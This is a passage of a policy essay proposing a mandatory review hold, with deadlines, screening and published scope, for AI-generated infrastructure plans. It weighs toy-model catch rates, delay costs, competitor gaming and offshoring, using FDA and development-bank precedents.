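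If this does not happen, the US representative must abstain or vote against the project, as Sanford (1998) explains in *Multilateral Development Banks Environmental Assessment and Information Policies*. Other countries can still approve it, so a villager who read the study and sent the bank good evidence of danger could persuade the United States to oppose a dam and still not stop it. PEER, an American group representing government environmental staff, has also alleged that nearly half of these banks' lending had received no environmental review.

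A hold point stops work until an inspector has made a specific check. For example, an inspector may have to check steel bars before builders pour concrete over them, because nobody can see the bars afterwards. At a witness point, the builders invite an inspector but may carry on if nobody comes. A hold point works well only for dangers that the engineers thought of when they wrote the inspection plan.

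### What a hold for AI-generated plans would need

A hold for AI-generated plans could combine the FDA's short deadline, the wide publication of the 120-day rule and a hold point's power to stop work. This is an inference from how those rules work and from the earlier cases, and none of their authors proposed it.

The trigger for a hold would have to be danger, not size. Since nobody can judge a plan's danger without reading it, every plan would need a quick screening. A screener could ask whether the plan might hurt people who have not agreed to it, whether anyone could stop the harm once it began, how far the design departs from ones already in use, and how many places will use it. The software update for ten desalination plants would trigger a hold, but a large, ordinary housing estate would not. The screener should give weight to the number of places planning to use a design, because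 a flaw in one that a hundred cities copy could do harm in each of them.

Screening will miss some dangerous plans. If it flags 70 per cent of them and the full review catches 90 per cent of those flagged, the hold stops 63 per cent of all dangerous plans. A trigger that also covers human plans would prevent clients from evading the hold by claiming that an engineer had drawn up the plan.

Someone would then have to review the whole plan, including the control software, and take responsibility for its effects on everything it connects to. For the desalination plant, one team would need both the restart logic and the grid model. That team should not depend on the utility for its fee, and it should start before the utility signs its main contracts, while the design is still easy to change.

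In the toy model, a team that only looks for dangers finds them at a rate of 0.5 a month. With coverage of 0.8, a five-month hold before any work begins would give a 0.73 chance of catching a dangerous plan, the same chance as over the whole five-year project. If the utility is waiting for a transformer anyway, the hold might not delay the plant. For the software update, which normally takes two months, the hold would raise the chance from 0.08 to 0.73.

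The reviewers should publish what they examined and what they left out, so that an outsider, such as a retired engineer, could point out gaps. They should also list where each design is in use, so that cities can learn from each other's failures. Some details, such as the full recipe for a dangerous chemical, would have to stay secret because publishing them would help the people the hold is meant to stop.

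Finally, the reviewers would need the power to halt the project, order temporary measures such as restarting the pumps by hand, and add a hold point at commissioning. The hardest choice is what happens when their time runs out. If plans are then approved by default, as drugs were when Frances Kelsey reviewed thalidomide, an overloaded office will let dangerous ones through, but refusing them by default could turn the hold into another queue. One compromise would be to require a signed decision by the deadline, allow one extension for a specific unanswered question, and fund enough reviewers to make this realistic.

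### Objections to a deliberate hold

The most obvious problem with a hold is its cost. If a five-month hold delays the city's water by five months, it costs $10 million, not counting the reviewers' pay. If a dangerous plan could cause a $2 billion blackout, the hold is worth that cost only if more than about 0.7 per cent of the plans held are dangerous. A hold on every AI-generated plan would probably fail that test. Emergency plans would need a faster route, perhaps with a small trial first and close monitoring afterwards.

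Competitors could also try to use the process to delay their rivals, and Mulligan's figures on generic drugs (cheaper copies of medicines whose patents have expired) show why. In 2015 the median generic took 42 months to win approval, and about a quarter of markets had only one approved generic maker. FDA research found that a single generic sold for 6 per cent less than the original brand, while two competing generics sold for 48 per cent less. Companies already selling a drug therefore gain a great deal when a rival's approval is slow. A bottled-water company might similarly raise one weak objection after another against the desalination plant. The rules could let rivals submit evidence but allow only the reviewers to extend a hold, though rivals would probably then lobby them.

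False confidence could do more damage than the delay itself. Gieringer suggests that a delay may make people more confident in a drug's safety, so more of them take it soon after approval. That is good if the reviewers looked for the right dangers. But if their coverage is 0.1, the five-month hold catches only 9 per cent of dangerous plans, and lenders and grid engineers may check the rest less carefully because someone has already approved them. An agency could measure its coverage by secretly including plans with known faults among those it reviews. If its reviewers kept missing a type of fault, the agency could stop vouching that plans were free of that fault until it found someone who could detect it.

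Projects may also move abroad. China overtook the United States in its share of the earliest human drug trials in 2021, according to HHS, which is arguing for faster American trials. However, HHS describes the FDA's 30-day period as comparable to those in China and Australia, and says most of the American delay occurs elsewhere. The preliminary stage that averages 380 days in the United States takes about 220 in China, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). So a short review with a firm deadline need not drive projects away, especially if a government also cuts the months when no review is taking place.

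A software company can move to avoid a hold, but a desalination plant has to be near the city it supplies. The hold would therefore have to apply where people carry out a plan, not where an AI produced it. The grid company could refuse to connect any plant whose control software had not cleared the hold, even if the software was written abroad. Its customers would still be exposed to plants across the border on the same grid, unless the neighbouring country had adopted the same rule.
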